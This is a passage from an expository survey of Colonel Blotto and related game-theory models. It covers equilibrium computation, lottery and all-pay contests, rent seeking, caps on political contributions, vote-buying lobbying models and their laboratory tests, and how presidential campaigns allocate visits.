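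If every player has one soldier, an equilibrium in fixed plans is easy to find. Whether this is also true when each player has two soldiers is an open question. But if ties are shared unequally, the problem is hard even when every player has one soldier and all players agree on the values.

The circuit needs more players as it grows, so it was unclear whether a small, fixed number could be enough. In October, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* that five are enough when tied players split the value equally, although their result requires greater accuracy as the game grows. If every player tied for first place instead receives the full value, an exact equilibrium in fixed plans is easy to compute, even for very large budgets.

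Two-player games can also be hard if they aren't constant-sum. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove this for games with only two battlefields, where each side's payoff rises in up to four steps as it sends more soldiers. They also give an efficient approximation method for games where the two sides' combined payoff has a simple enough structure.

In games with three or more players, the probabilities in an equilibrium can be irrational even when all the payoffs are rational. A computer that works with fractions can only approximate such an equilibrium. A two-player constant-sum game with whole soldiers and rational battlefield values always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, because its linear program has a rational solution.

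### Choosing a method and checking the answer

For two players who agree on the values, the choice depends mainly on whether forces are divisible:

| Game | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole soldiers, moderate numbers | Flow program | Exact equilibrium |
| Whole soldiers, very large armies | Sampling | Approximate equilibrium |
| Divisible forces, General Lotto marginals fit | Exact coupling | Exact equilibrium |
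| Divisible forces, any other case | Approximation scheme | Approximate equilibrium |

With more players and soldiers that can't be divided, the sampling method still runs efficiently but finds a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium. Here, a coordinator draws allocations for all players together, and no player expects to gain by deciding in advance to ignore the allocation drawn for them.

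Another option is to use search methods without guarantees. *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Vié, 2021) repeatedly combines and mutates the strategies that perform best. The results matched a known equilibrium when the two sides had equal budgets, but there was no known solution to compare them with when the budgets were unequal.

A user can check the output of any of these methods without knowing the solution or trusting the program. In a two-player constant-sum game, let $R_A$ be the most that side A could win against B's computed strategy, and $R_B$ the most that B could win against A's. If the total value is $V$, then

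$$R_A+R_B-V$$

is the sum of what the two sides could gain by switching. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

In the running example, suppose a program gives the stronger side commitments uniform between 0 and 40, and the weaker side commitments uniform between 0 and 24. The stronger side's best reply wins about 4.17 battlefields, and the weaker side's wins 1.5. The total is 5.67, but there are only five battlefields, so at least one side can gain a third of a battlefield or more by switching to its best reply. If the weaker side uses the correct strategy instead, the stronger side's best reply wins 3.5 and the total is exactly five.

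The dynamic program finds both best replies when forces are whole soldiers, but when forces are divisible, the search must include replies just above each commitment the strategy uses. In the 60-against-40 example, a check in whole units gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the faulty strategy passes. The full check gives 2/3 + 5/12, which exceeds the total of 1 by 1/12.

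## Rent seeking: when effort costs money and winning is partly luck

Under the lottery rule, spending slightly more than a rival barely raises the chance of winning, so players don't need to randomise and can work out a good fixed plan by hand.

### Spending in proportion to value

In *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958), Friedman, who worked at M & M's Candies, treated the division of an advertising budget among areas and media as a game. In Kovenock and Roberson's restatement, each side divides its budget among battlefields in proportion to their values.

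To see why, consider what one more unit is worth. If the sides commit $x_j$ and $y_j$ to a battlefield of value $v_j$, an extra unit raises the first side's expected winnings there by about

$$\frac{v_j\,y_j}{(x_j+y_j)^2}.$$

Let the budgets be $A$ and $B$ and the total value $V$. If both sides spend in proportion to value, then $x_j=Av_j/V$ and $y_j=Bv_j/V$, and the extra unit is worth

$$\frac{BV}{(A+B)^2}.$$

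The battlefield's value cancels, so an extra unit adds the same amount on every battlefield and the first side gains nothing by moving one. Moving more units lowers its expected winnings, because each extra unit on a battlefield adds less than the one before. The same argument holds for the second side, so this is an equilibrium. The first side wins each battlefield with probability $A/(A+B)$.

Suppose one side has 100 units and the other has 60, and they compete over five battlefields worth 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 points. The stronger side sends 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units, and the weaker side sends 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6. The stronger side expects to win 62.5 of the 100 points. It can publish its plan in advance, since no reply raises the weaker side's expected score above 37.5.

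An unbalanced plan is still a mistake. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) use a formula from Kovenock and Arjona to give the best reply to any fixed plan. They compare the reply to pouring water. A player spends first where a unit earns most, until the return there falls to that of the next-best battlefield, then spends on both, and so on. On every battlefield the player contests, the two sides' combined force is proportional to the square root of the product of the battlefield's value and the rival's commitment there.

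For example, suppose the five battlefields are equally valuable and the weaker side sends 25, 16, 9, 9 and 1. The square roots are 5, 4, 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 16. The two sides have 160 units between them, so the combined forces on the battlefields should be 50, 40, 30, 30 and 10. The stronger side therefore sends 25, 24, 21, 21 and 9. It wins 3.4 battlefields on average, compared with 3.125 if the weaker side had spread its force evenly.

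### Why luck helps the weaker side

In the running example, with 20 units against 12 on every battlefield, the weaker side wins an average of 1.875 battlefields (37.5%), compared with 1.5 (30%) under the highest-bid rule.

The difference comes from how much the stronger side's extra units improve its chance of winning. Its first 12 units on a battlefield match its rival's and give it an even chance. The remaining eight raise that chance only to 62.5%. Under the highest-bid rule, the same eight units would turn an even chance into a certain win, so the weaker side has to give up some battlefields to compete on the others. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

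Under the lottery rule, guerrilla warfare is a bad idea. If the weaker side sends 20 units to each of three battlefields and abandons the other two, it wins only 1.5 battlefields on average. The units it moved would have helped more on the battlefields it abandoned, because the first few units on a battlefield raise the chance of winning it the most.

If the weaker side has a fraction $r$ of the stronger side's budget, its share is $r/(1+r)$ under the lottery rule and at best $r/2$ under the highest-bid rule. These shares are equal when the budgets are equal, and luck matters most to a very weak side. With 20 units against 100 on five battlefields, the weaker side wins an average of 0.83 battlefields under the lottery rule, but none under the highest-bid rule if its opponent wins ties.

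An even spread is an equilibrium only when luck plays a large enough part. If the win rule squares both commitments (an exponent of 2), sending 12 units against 20 wins a battlefield only 26% of the time, for an expected total of 1.32 battlefields. The weaker side would do better to send 20 units to each of three battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson cite 2005 work by Robson that covers exponents up to 1, where each extra unit always adds less than the one before.

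### More players and different values

Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, prove that under the lottery rule the proportional plan is the only equilibrium for any number of players, as long as they agree on the values. Each player's expected share of the total value equals its share of the combined budget. If a third side with 40 units joins the running example, the three sides win 2.5, 1.5 and 1 battlefields on average.

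When players value the battlefields differently, the proportional rule fails, but Liu and colleagues prove that each side still expects to win at least its budget share of the total value, measured by its own valuations. A side could copy its rival's proportions, scaled to its own budget, and win each battlefield with probability $A/(A+B)$, which is its budget share. In equilibrium it must do at least as well.

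Both sides usually do better than their floor. In the earlier game of two harbours and two hills, each side has 100 units. Red values each harbour at 4 and each hill at 1, and Blue has the opposite preferences. In equilibrium, each side sends 40 units to each place it values highly and 10 to each of the others. Each expects 6.8 points, compared with a floor of 5.

This game has three equilibria under the highest-bid rule and only one under the lottery rule. But the lottery rule also produces three if each side values its favourite places more than about 5.8 times as highly as the others. At ten to one, each side expects 18.4 of its 22 points in the balanced equilibrium. In another equilibrium, Blue sends about 29 units to each harbour, although it cares little for harbours. Red responds with almost 50 units at each, which leaves it less than one unit for the two hills together. Blue then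 expects 20.4 points and Red 12.6.

*A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations* (2018) describes all the equilibria for two players and proves that at least one exists for any finite number of players. Finding these equilibria takes more work than in Friedman's game. Osório (2013), in *The lottery Blotto game*, reports a way to compute every equilibrium in fixed plans for any values. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* notes that when the players value the items differently, the results are generally numerical approximations, not formulas.

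### When spending is a real cost

In the games so far, players had no other use for their money, but a firm that lobbies for an import licence could have kept what it spent. Economists call the value of such a privilege a rent, and spending to obtain it rent seeking. Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of rent seeking uses the lottery rule and treats every unit spent as a loss.

Let $n$ rivals compete for one prize of value $V$. If one of them spends $x$ and the others spend $Y$ in total, its expected profit is

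$$V\frac{x}{x+Y}-x.$$

It should keep spending until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly the unit's cost, which is 1:

$$\frac{VY}{(x+Y)^2}=1.$$

If all the rivals spend the same amount, then $Y=(n-1)x$, and the condition becomes

$$x=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V.$$

For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
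| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The third column shows rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the rivals together spend competing for it. Each rival spends less as the number of rivals grows, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize.

Most of this spending cancels out. If two rivals each spent 12.5 instead of 25, their chances would still be even, and each would expect a profit of 37.5. But they can't rely on each other to spend so little, because at that level an extra unit of spending adds about 2 to expected winnings and costs 1, so each would be tempted to spend more.

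Under the lottery rule, a player who faces no rival wins the whole prize by spending any amount, however small. *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests* (Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic in markets where a firm can profit from high demand only by supplying a lot. In its model, part of the prize goes to a fictitious extra player and is lost to the real players.

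Suppose the fictitious player always spends 10 and the prize is 100. A firm with no real rival then spends about 22 and collects 68. Two rival firms spend about 24 each, close to Tullock's 25, and together lose 17 of the prize to the fictitious player. The correction therefore matters much more for a lone firm than for two evenly matched ones.

### When the highest bid wins

Under the highest-bid rule, the same contest becomes an all-pay auction. Two rivals who each value the prize at 100 have no equilibrium in fixed plans, since each would want to bid just above the other or not at all. In equilibrium, each draws a bid uniformly between 0 and 100. A bid of $x$ then wins with probability $x/100$ and earns an average of

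$$100\times\frac{x}{100}-x=0.$$

Every bid in the range does equally well, so neither rival can gain by changing its strategy. The average bid is 50, so the two rivals together spend 100 on average, twice as much as under the lottery rule. Half the time their bids add up to more than the prize is worth. With ten rivals who all use the same strategy, the average bid falls to 10, and the average total is still 100.

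Firms waste less money when they value the prize unequally. If one firm values it at 100 and the other at 60, the second never bids more than 60, so the first has no reason to go higher. The first firm draws its bid uniformly between 0 and 60. The second stays out with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws its bid the same way. Their average bids are 30 and 18, for a total of 48. The first firm's average profit is 40 and the second's is zero.

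These are the same kinds of bids as in the General Lotto game, where a limited budget in effect puts a price on each unit. When units also have a real price, the two prices are added together.

### Blotto with money that keeps its value

Dmitriy Kvasov introduced a Blotto game of this kind in 2007 for equal budgets, and Roberson and Kvasov extended it to unequal ones. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* treats it as a set of all-pay auctions linked only by the bidders' budgets.

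Suppose that 100 units again face 60 over five battlefields, that each unit costs 1, and that each battlefield is worth 100. In equilibrium, one more unit would bring the weaker side 2.5 and the stronger side 1.5. Both figures are above the unit's cost of 1, so both sides use all their units. Dividing a battlefield's value by these figures gives implicit prizes of 40 and about 67, the same as in the General Lotto game, so the marginal distributions are the classic ones.

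In the earlier example, where each battlefield is worth 40 and the stronger side holds some money back, the marginal distributions have the same form as in the classic game, but as if the two sides had 77 and 60 to spend. The stronger side commits between 0 and 31 to each battlefield instead of between 0 and 40, and the weaker side gives up each battlefield 23% of the time instead of 40%.

For $n\ge3$ battlefields worth $v$ each, and budgets $A\ge B$, Roberson and Kvasov prove that the classic form carries over when

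$$B>\frac2n\min\{v,A\}.$$

In the classic game, the condition is $B>2A/n$. The new condition is easier to meet when battlefields are worth little, because the stronger side then chooses not to use its full advantage. With five battlefields worth 40 each and a stronger side with 100 units, the limit falls from 40 units to 16. A weaker side with 18 units would win nothing in the classic game. Here, on average, its opponent uses only about 42 units and it wins 1.06 battlefields.

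If the rival has fewer than 16 units, the stronger side does better by matching the rival's entire force on every battlefield. Against 10 units this costs 50 and leaves a profit of 150, if the stronger side wins ties. But it can't do this every time, because a rival that expected it would send no units, and the stronger side could then win every battlefield at almost no cost.

In the equilibrium that Roberson and Kvasov construct, the stronger side sends exactly 10 units to a given battlefield three-quarters of the time, and otherwise sends a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. It uses about 44 units on average. The weaker side always sends nothing to at least three battlefields. A quarter of the time it divides 4 units at random between the other two, and the rest of the time it sends between 4 and 10 units to just one of them. It wins 0.16 battlefields on average, which are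 worth exactly as much as the units it uses cost.

At this boundary, the weaker side's profit drops from 24 with slightly more than 16 units to zero with slightly fewer. Predictions are less reliable below the boundary because other equilibria exist with different payoffs. When battlefields are worth more, there is an intermediate range, much as in the classic game, where the weaker side spends its whole budget on two battlefields at a time.

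Kovenock and Roberson give the corresponding solution under the lottery rule. With 100 units against 60 and battlefields worth 40 each, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Lottery rule | Highest-bid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's average spending | 50 | 77 |
| Weaker side's average spending | 50 | 60 |
| Stronger side's average profit | 50 | 45 |
| Weaker side's average profit | 50 | 17 |

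Luck benefits both sides here because it gives them less reason to outspend each other. It also means that battlefields must be worth more before budgets limit spending. Under the lottery rule, the weaker side runs out of money when each battlefield is worth 48, and the stronger side when each is worth about 85. Under the highest-bid rule, this happens at 24 and 67. *An asymmetric lottery Blotto game with a possible budget surplus* (Kim and Kim, 2017) also studies lottery contests in which players don't know their opponents' budgets.

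### Whole units and other kinds of cost

Roberson and Kvasov assume that forces are divisible and that every unit costs the same. Kaźmierowski's method, which treats unspent units as if they were sent to one extra battlefield, drops both assumptions. It allows one cost for obtaining units and another for sending them to a particular battlefield, and both costs may rise in any pattern. On a laptop-class processor, it solved games with 50 units a side and 30 battlefields in about 15 seconds when each unit cost the same, and 20 seconds when costs rose with the square of the number of units committed.

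In these games, a player can lower its rival's score without lowering its own. One of Kaźmierowski's examples has two battlefields and up to two units a side. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each unit costs 1. Sending nothing is an equilibrium strategy, and so is sending one unit to each battlefield. If both players send nothing, both score zero. If one switches to sending one unit to each battlefield, it wins both but pays 2, so its score stays at zero while its rival's falls to −2. If both send one unit to each battlefield, they tie on both and each scores −2.

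Any equilibrium strategy for one player still forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, as in a constant-sum game. But the equilibria can differ in how much the players waste, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will play.

Kaźmierowski's experiments with equal budgets suggest that this uncertainty about spending arises only at certain unit costs. With four battlefields and 40 units a side, each player uses exactly 8 units on average when a unit costs 0.4. When it costs 0.5, the average can be anything from 4 to 8. The amount was uncertain only when the players had units to spare and 1 divided by the unit cost was a whole number. This pattern held in every test, but Kaźmierowski offers it only as a hypothesis.

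### Caps on political spending

The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale argued in 1998 that a legal limit on political contributions can raise the total contributed, even though a limit seems like an obvious way to stop rivals from wasting money by outspending each other.

Suppose the two firms that value a political favour at 100 and 60 compete for it, and the larger contribution wins. Without a limit, they give 48 in total on average. If neither may give more than 28, both give 28, and the total rises to 56. Each then has an even chance of winning, so the first firm expects a net gain of 50 − 28 = 22 and the second expects 30 − 28 = 2. Both do better than they would by staying out, and a firm that gave less than 28 would lose for certain.

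| Limit for each firm | Average total |
|---|---|
| None, or any limit above 30 | 48 |
| 28 | 56 |
| 24 | 48 |
| 20 | 40 |

Without the limit, the second firm stays out 40% of the time because the first can outbid it. With the limit, the first can no longer do so, so the second firm always competes and the first has to give the maximum allowed. The firm that values the favour less also wins it half the time, up from 30%.

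The argument depends on the rivals valuing the favour differently. If both firms valued it at 100, they would give 100 in total without a limit, and no limit could raise that. The argument also assumes that each firm knows what the favour is worth to the other, and that the decision rests with a single official rather than a legislature in which a firm must win over a majority.

The effect disappears if luck matters enough. Under the lottery rule, the same two firms give about 23.4 and 14.1, or 37.5 in total. With a limit of 20, the first firm gives 20 and the second gives slightly more than before, 14.6, so the total falls to 34.6. Any limit below 23.4 reduces the total in this example.

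The limit must also be rigid, as Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein pointed out in 2006. Firms can often get round a limit at extra expense, for instance by paying lawyers to find another channel. Suppose that each unit above 28 costs a firm 2 instead of 1. The firms then choose their total outlays, including what they spend on evasion, exactly as they would choose their contributions without a limit. Their outlays still average 48, but the contributions that reach the politician fall to about 41.

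## Lobbying and elections: when a majority decides

The argument about contribution limits assumed that a single official grants the favour, but passing a law usually takes more than half the votes in a legislature. Under this majority objective, a side's average number of wins is a poor guide to its chance of winning a majority.

### Why averages are not enough

In a five-seat legislature, a party that wins every seat two-thirds of the time and none otherwise averages 3.3 seats. A party that always wins exactly three seats has a lower average, 3, but always controls the legislature.

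When total value counts, the marginal distributions determine the expected payoff, but when a majority decides, the coupling matters too. Under best play in the running example, the side with 60 units wins 1.5 battlefields on average. It would have a majority half the time if it won three battlefields half the time and none otherwise, but it would never have a majority if it always won one or two.

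Suppose the side with 100 units draws its commitments from the pentagon used earlier, and its rival sends 20 units to each of three battlefields. The rival wins each of them half the time, so it averages 1.5 wins whichever three it picks. If the three are next to one another on the pentagon, the first side's commitments to them tend to be low together, and the rival wins all three one time in ten. It never wins all three with any other choice. Knowing how the battlefields are arranged therefore helps the rival when a majority decides, although it didn't help when the rival wanted the largest total.

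The stronger side can more simply put 20 units on every battlefield, which is its best fixed plan. If it keeps tied battlefields, this guarantees it at least three wins, and so a majority, even if it announces the plan. If a coin toss settles each tie instead, a rival with exactly 60 units can match it on three battlefields and win all three tosses one time in eight, but a rival with 59 units has no chance. With an odd number $n$ of equal battlefields, an even split is safe as long as the rival has less than $(n+1)/(2n)$ of the stronger side's force. The running example is exactly on this boundary. When budgets are closer than that, both sides have to randomise.

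### Two lobbyists buying votes

Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, applied the majority objective to a legislature. Two lobbyists with equal budgets, one for a measure and one against it, make secret offers to the voters. Each voter sides with the higher offer. The lobbyists care so much more about winning than about money that they ignore what they spend.

The voting rule need not be a simple majority. With three voters, the possibilities are:

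| Votes needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|
| One particular voter | Both lobbyists spend everything on that voter |
| Any two | Both can use the disc construction |
| All three | The opponent of the measure wins |
| The chair and at least one other | No equilibrium exists |

When all three votes are needed, the supporter can't outbid an opponent with the same budget on every vote. The opponent only has to be unpredictable enough that the supporter can't match its bids exactly.

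In the last case, suppose each lobbyist has 100 units. If the opponent offers the chair 96 and the other two voters 2 each, the supporter must offer the chair at least 96 and keep at least 2 for another voter, so the chair's offer must be between 96 and 98. If the opponent instead offers the chair 99 and the others 0.5 each, the supporter must offer the chair between 99 and 99.5. These ranges don't overlap, and the opponent can keep creating new ones ever closer to 100.

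To guarantee some fixed chance of success, the supporter would have to put at least that much probability in every range. There are infinitely many ranges, so the probabilities would add up to more than 1, and the guaranteed chance must therefore be zero. But an equilibrium can't leave the supporter with zero chance either, because whatever the opponent does, some reply gives the supporter a chance. Even if the opponent offers everything to the chair, the supporter can do the same and might win the coin tosses.

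The lack of an equilibrium has limited practical importance, because the opponent can get as close to certain victory as it likes without reaching it. If it chooses at random among ten plans with separate ranges, the supporter has at most a one in ten chance of winning. With a hundred such plans, the chance is at most one in a hundred. Young proved that no equilibrium exists when exactly one voter has a veto but can't pass the measure alone, and conjectured that one exists in all other cases.

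### What a vote is worth

If the opponent of the measure has far more money than the supporter, the opponent doesn't need to randomise its offers. It can offer voters enough that the supporter can't afford to buy any group of voters that could pass the measure. Young looked for the cheapest set of offers that does this.

With five equal voters and a supporter who has 60 units, the cheapest safe offers are again an even split of 20 units each, or 100 in total. Now suppose a chair has two votes, three other members have one each, and a measure needs three votes to pass. The cheapest safe offers are then 40 to the chair and 20 to each of the others. The total is still 100, and the chair gets 40% of it, the same as its share of the votes.

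Young approximated the solution for equal budgets by computer and found that the chair gets half the money. For a chair with three votes and four members with one each, the chair's share rises from 43% when budgets are very unequal to about 56% when they are equal. Two standard measures of voting power, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, give that chair 60% and 64%. The value of a vote to lobbyists therefore depends on how evenly matched their budgets are, which the usual indices don't account for.

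Votes can have prices even if only one lobbyist is buying. Young (1977), in *Lobbying and Campaigning with Applications to the Measure of Power*, used the example of New York City's Board of Estimate, where three members had four votes each and five had two. If every member would accept $1,000, the three large members form the cheapest majority. But each can hold out for $2,000, because the lobbyist would have to pay that much to replace one of them with two small members. Competition between the sellers sets the price here, and the lobbyist pays $6,000 to three members who would have accepted $3,000 in total.

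### Buying more votes than a majority needs

The even split also appears when one lobby moves first and the other can see its offers. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) give the losing lobby a last chance to attack the winner's coalition, and find that a large coalition can then be cheaper to buy than a bare majority.

Suppose five legislators don't care whether a bill passes. The first lobby wants it to pass, and the second is willing to spend up to 60 units to stop it. A lobby pays only the legislators who vote its way.

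| Votes the first lobby buys | Votes the second must take back | Price of each vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 100 |

If the first lobby buys only a bare majority, losing any one vote defeats the bill, so it must pay at least 60 for each vote. For each extra vote the first lobby buys, the second must buy back one more to block the bill, so the first can pay less per vote. It should pay the same for every vote, because the second lobby will buy back the cheapest ones. If passage is worth at least 100 to the first lobby, it buys all five votes at 20 each and the second lobby spends nothing. Otherwise, the first lobby offers nothing and the bill fails.

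Large coalitions are less attractive when legislators dislike the bill, because the lobby has to compensate every member it recruits. If each needs an extra 25 units, the three totals become 255, 220 and 225, and four votes are cheapest. If each needs an extra 70, the totals become 390, 400 and 450, and a bare majority is cheapest. In general, coalitions are larger when the second lobby is willing to pay more and smaller when legislators are more hostile to the bill.

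Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, gave a counterexample to the original paper's necessary condition for a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the counterexample in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*. They repaired the condition by assuming that the winner doesn't bribe every member of its coalition, which excludes cases like the one in the table.

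### Who gets the last word

The second lobby's advantage comes entirely from moving last. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, recount the dispute over whether to assume that lobbies move in turn. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman saw no reason why one group should have to wait for the other before approaching legislators. Groseclose and Snyder had already argued that a lobby that wants change must assemble a coalition against the status quo, and that the defenders can often attack that coalition later.

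A single round of simultaneous offers is also hard to defend, because a lobby that learns it has been outbid has every reason to raise its offer. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004) therefore let two parties bid in sequence and examined how their budgets and the voters' preferences determine the winner and the payments.

In a simple version, five legislators are again indifferent, and the lobbies take turns raising their offers in whole units, getting back any offer that the rival tops. A lobby with 60 units can never hold three votes at a combined price above 60, so its opponent can win with only a few units more than 60 by always retaking the cheapest votes it needs for a majority. If the opponent could make offers only once, before the 60-unit lobby, it would need 100. Being able to respond removes most of the last mover's advantage, so a small lead in money becomes decisive.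 Legislators' own views still matter, because the less popular lobby has to spend part of its budget overcoming them.

These models differ on how much money a lobby needs and how many votes it should buy. Which one applies depends on whether offers become known and how long the bidding can continue, and both are hard to observe when bargaining is private.

### A laboratory test

Fehrler and Schneider tested the Groseclose-Snyder model on students in Zurich. 162 students took part in games with seven legislators, and 112 in games with three. The students played the lobbies, and computer programs played the legislators, voting for whichever option paid them more after accounting for their own preferences. In half of the sessions the lobbies made their offers one after the other, as in the model, and in the other half they made them at the same time.

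In the games with seven legislators, passing the bill was worth 300 points to the first lobby. The researchers varied what defeating it was worth to the second lobby, and how strongly the legislators opposed the bill. The table gives the average number of legislators the first lobby made offers to when all seven had the same preferences. The predictions are for lobbies that move in turn.

| Second lobby's prize | Each legislator's opposition | Predicted | Moves in turn | Simultaneous moves |
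|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 180 | 19.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

The students bought supermajorities and mostly adjusted them in the predicted direction. The clearest failure is in the fourth row, where a coalition costing 238 points would have secured a prize of 300, but about a third of first lobbies offered nothing and the bill passed only 49% of the time. Some second lobbies also spent more than their prize was worth, apparently for the pleasure of winning.

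When players moved in turn, the predictions explained 42% of the variation in the number of offers across these five cases and 21% of the variation in total bids. When players moved simultaneously, the figures fell to 10% and 3%. These lower figures measure how well the sequential predictions hold when their main assumption, that players move in turn, is false. They don't test the theory of simultaneous games, because the researchers had no such theory for seven legislators.

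Lobbies that moved first usually made all their recruits equally expensive to buy back, as the model requires. They did so in 85% to 100% of the relevant cases when legislators were identical and the lobbies moved in turn, but in only about a third when some legislators already supported the bill. The lower figure is more informative because offering identical legislators the same amount takes no strategic insight.

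With only three legislators, the researchers could also compute equilibria for simultaneous offers. In one case, the first lobby's equilibrium offers averaged 2.25 points in total when moves were simultaneous and 5 when it moved first. In the laboratory it offered about 6.7 and 6.5 respectively. It also won more often with simultaneous moves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Equilibrium theory predicted fairly well which coalitions would be larger, but it predicted poorly how much the lobbies would pay.

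### A government that picks its battles

Governments also lobby legislators. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2022) models a government that faces many interest groups, each concerned with one law. Each contest is a vote in the legislature, decided by the lottery rule, with the government's political capital on one side and the group's lobbying on the other. The government cares about the total harm from the laws it loses rather than winning more than half of them.

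Suppose there are 100 laws, each worth 1 unit to its interest group, and the government has 25 units of capital. If it can't make deals, it spends in proportion to each law's importance, which here is 0.25 units per law. Each group responds by spending 0.25, so the government wins half the time. More generally, if the government's capital is a fraction $Z$ of the laws' total value to the groups, it wins each contest with probability $\sqrt Z$.

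Langtry then lets the government concede a law in return for a contribution. Each deal adds to the government's resources and leaves one fewer law to defend. If each group that gets a deal contributes 1 unit, the government can concede 38 laws, which gives it 63 units to defend the other 62. At 1 unit per law, no group finds fighting worthwhile, and the government wins all 62. It concedes the least harmful laws, and if no law does much harm, it concedes them all and keeps the contributions.

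Langtry's example is the Obama administration's deal with drug companies over the Affordable Care Act. The administration dropped a plan to allow imports of cheaper medicines. The industry agreed to provide $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage and was willing to spend $150 million on supportive advertising. Leaked emails showing that officials helped direct the advertising make the exchange plausible in this case, but one case chosen to motivate a model can't show how often governments behave this way.

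Campaign contributions may also not buy policy at all. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) revisit Tullock's puzzle of why American politics attracts so little money when the policies at stake are worth so much, and argue that contributions are mainly a form of political participation and consumption. Low spending alone doesn't refute the vote-buying models, since a lobby in Groseclose and Snyder's model may secure a valuable law cheaply while its opponent pays nothing. But if most donors give because they enjoy taking part, contribution records are the wrong data for testing a model of bribes.

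### Promises to voters

Candidates can also compete for votes with promises, which use up resources only if the candidate wins. Roger Myerson modeled this in 1993 with a version of the General Lotto game, in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*. Every candidate can promise the same average amount per voter, say 100 units, but may promise some voters more than others. Each voter chooses the candidate who promises them the most.

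With two candidates, the solution is the same as for equal budgets: each candidate draws the promise to each voter uniformly between 0 and 200, and no opposing strategy wins more than half the votes on average. This solution also works when candidates seek a majority, because with a very large electorate and independent draws, a candidate's vote share and average promise are both almost exactly their expected values.

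If $K$ candidates compete and the one with the most votes wins, the probability that a promise is below $x$ becomes

$$\left(\frac{x}{100K}\right)^{1/(K-1)},\qquad 0\le x\le 100K.$$

The chance of beating all $K-1$ rivals for a vote is therefore $x/(100K)$, which again rises in proportion to the amount promised. For three candidates, the distribution has the same shape as in the earlier Blotto game with three equal players.

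Candidates make more unequal promises when more of them are running. Each candidate promises the luckiest tenth of voters 19% of the money in a two-way race, 27% in a three-way race and 65% in a ten-way race. A candidate who needs only a tenth of the vote can neglect most voters. Myerson found the strongest incentives to do this under voting rules that guarantee minorities representation in elections for several seats.

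The voters in this model are all alike and care only about what they receive. The result concerns the incentives a voting system creates and doesn't predict which groups a real party will favour.

### What presidential campaigns do

US presidential elections seem like a natural test of Blotto theory because nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to one candidate, and a majority of electoral votes wins the presidency. Young's 1977 report applied its models to the division of presidential campaign funds. Primaries are a different problem because they take place one after another.

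The best-known prediction is the "3/2's rule" that Steven Brams and Morton Davis proposed in 1974. They argued that campaigns should spend in proportion to a state's electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. Suppose one state has four times as many voters and electoral votes as another. If voters decide independently, random variation in the vote share is half as large in the bigger state, so a small shift in opinion is twice as likely to change the winner there. Because four times as many electoral votes are also at stake, the same percentage increase in spending is worth eight times as much in the bigger state, which matches the rule's ratio of $4^{3/2}=8$.

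Brams and Davis found that the rule described candidates' campaign time fairly well. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook disputed this in 1975, arguing that a proportional rule fitted better once it accounted for how competitive each state was. The assumption of independent voters is also doubtful. If the main uncertainty is a swing that moves a whole state together, a large state is no easier to tip than a small one, and the factor of eight falls to four.

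David Strömberg's 2008 study used a more realistic model, in which candidates maximize their chance of winning the election and allow for state and national swings. In this model, candidates should focus on states that are likely both to be close and to decide the national result. Strömberg found a correlation of 0.9 between the predicted and actual distributions of candidates' visits in both 2000 and 2004.

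That is strong evidence that campaigns concentrate on the states most likely to matter, but not for the classic Blotto game in particular. In Strömberg's model, an extra visit changes a state's odds only slightly, so both candidates can follow a predictable plan and go to the same places. If campaigns with equal budgets maximized total electoral votes under the highest-bid rule, the solution would have each one, one time in ten, commit less than a fifth of its usual amount to a given state, however valuable the state. Repeated visits by both candidates to the same close states fit Strömberg's model much better.

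Visit and spending records can't show whether campaigns randomise, because each election supplies only one allocation per candidate, and the set of competitive states changes before the next. Campaigns also watch each other and adjust from week to week, so a final total may combine an initial plan with many responses to the opponent. A good match between predicted and actual visits doesn't show that visits win votes, because two campaigns that both overestimated the effect of visits could produce the same pattern as two that judged it correctly.

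## Spending one budget over a series of battles

Presidential primaries take place over several months, so a candidate who loses an early state can change plans before the next one votes. Armies on campaign and tennis players can also change plans between contests. All three have to decide how much to hold back for contests that may never take place.

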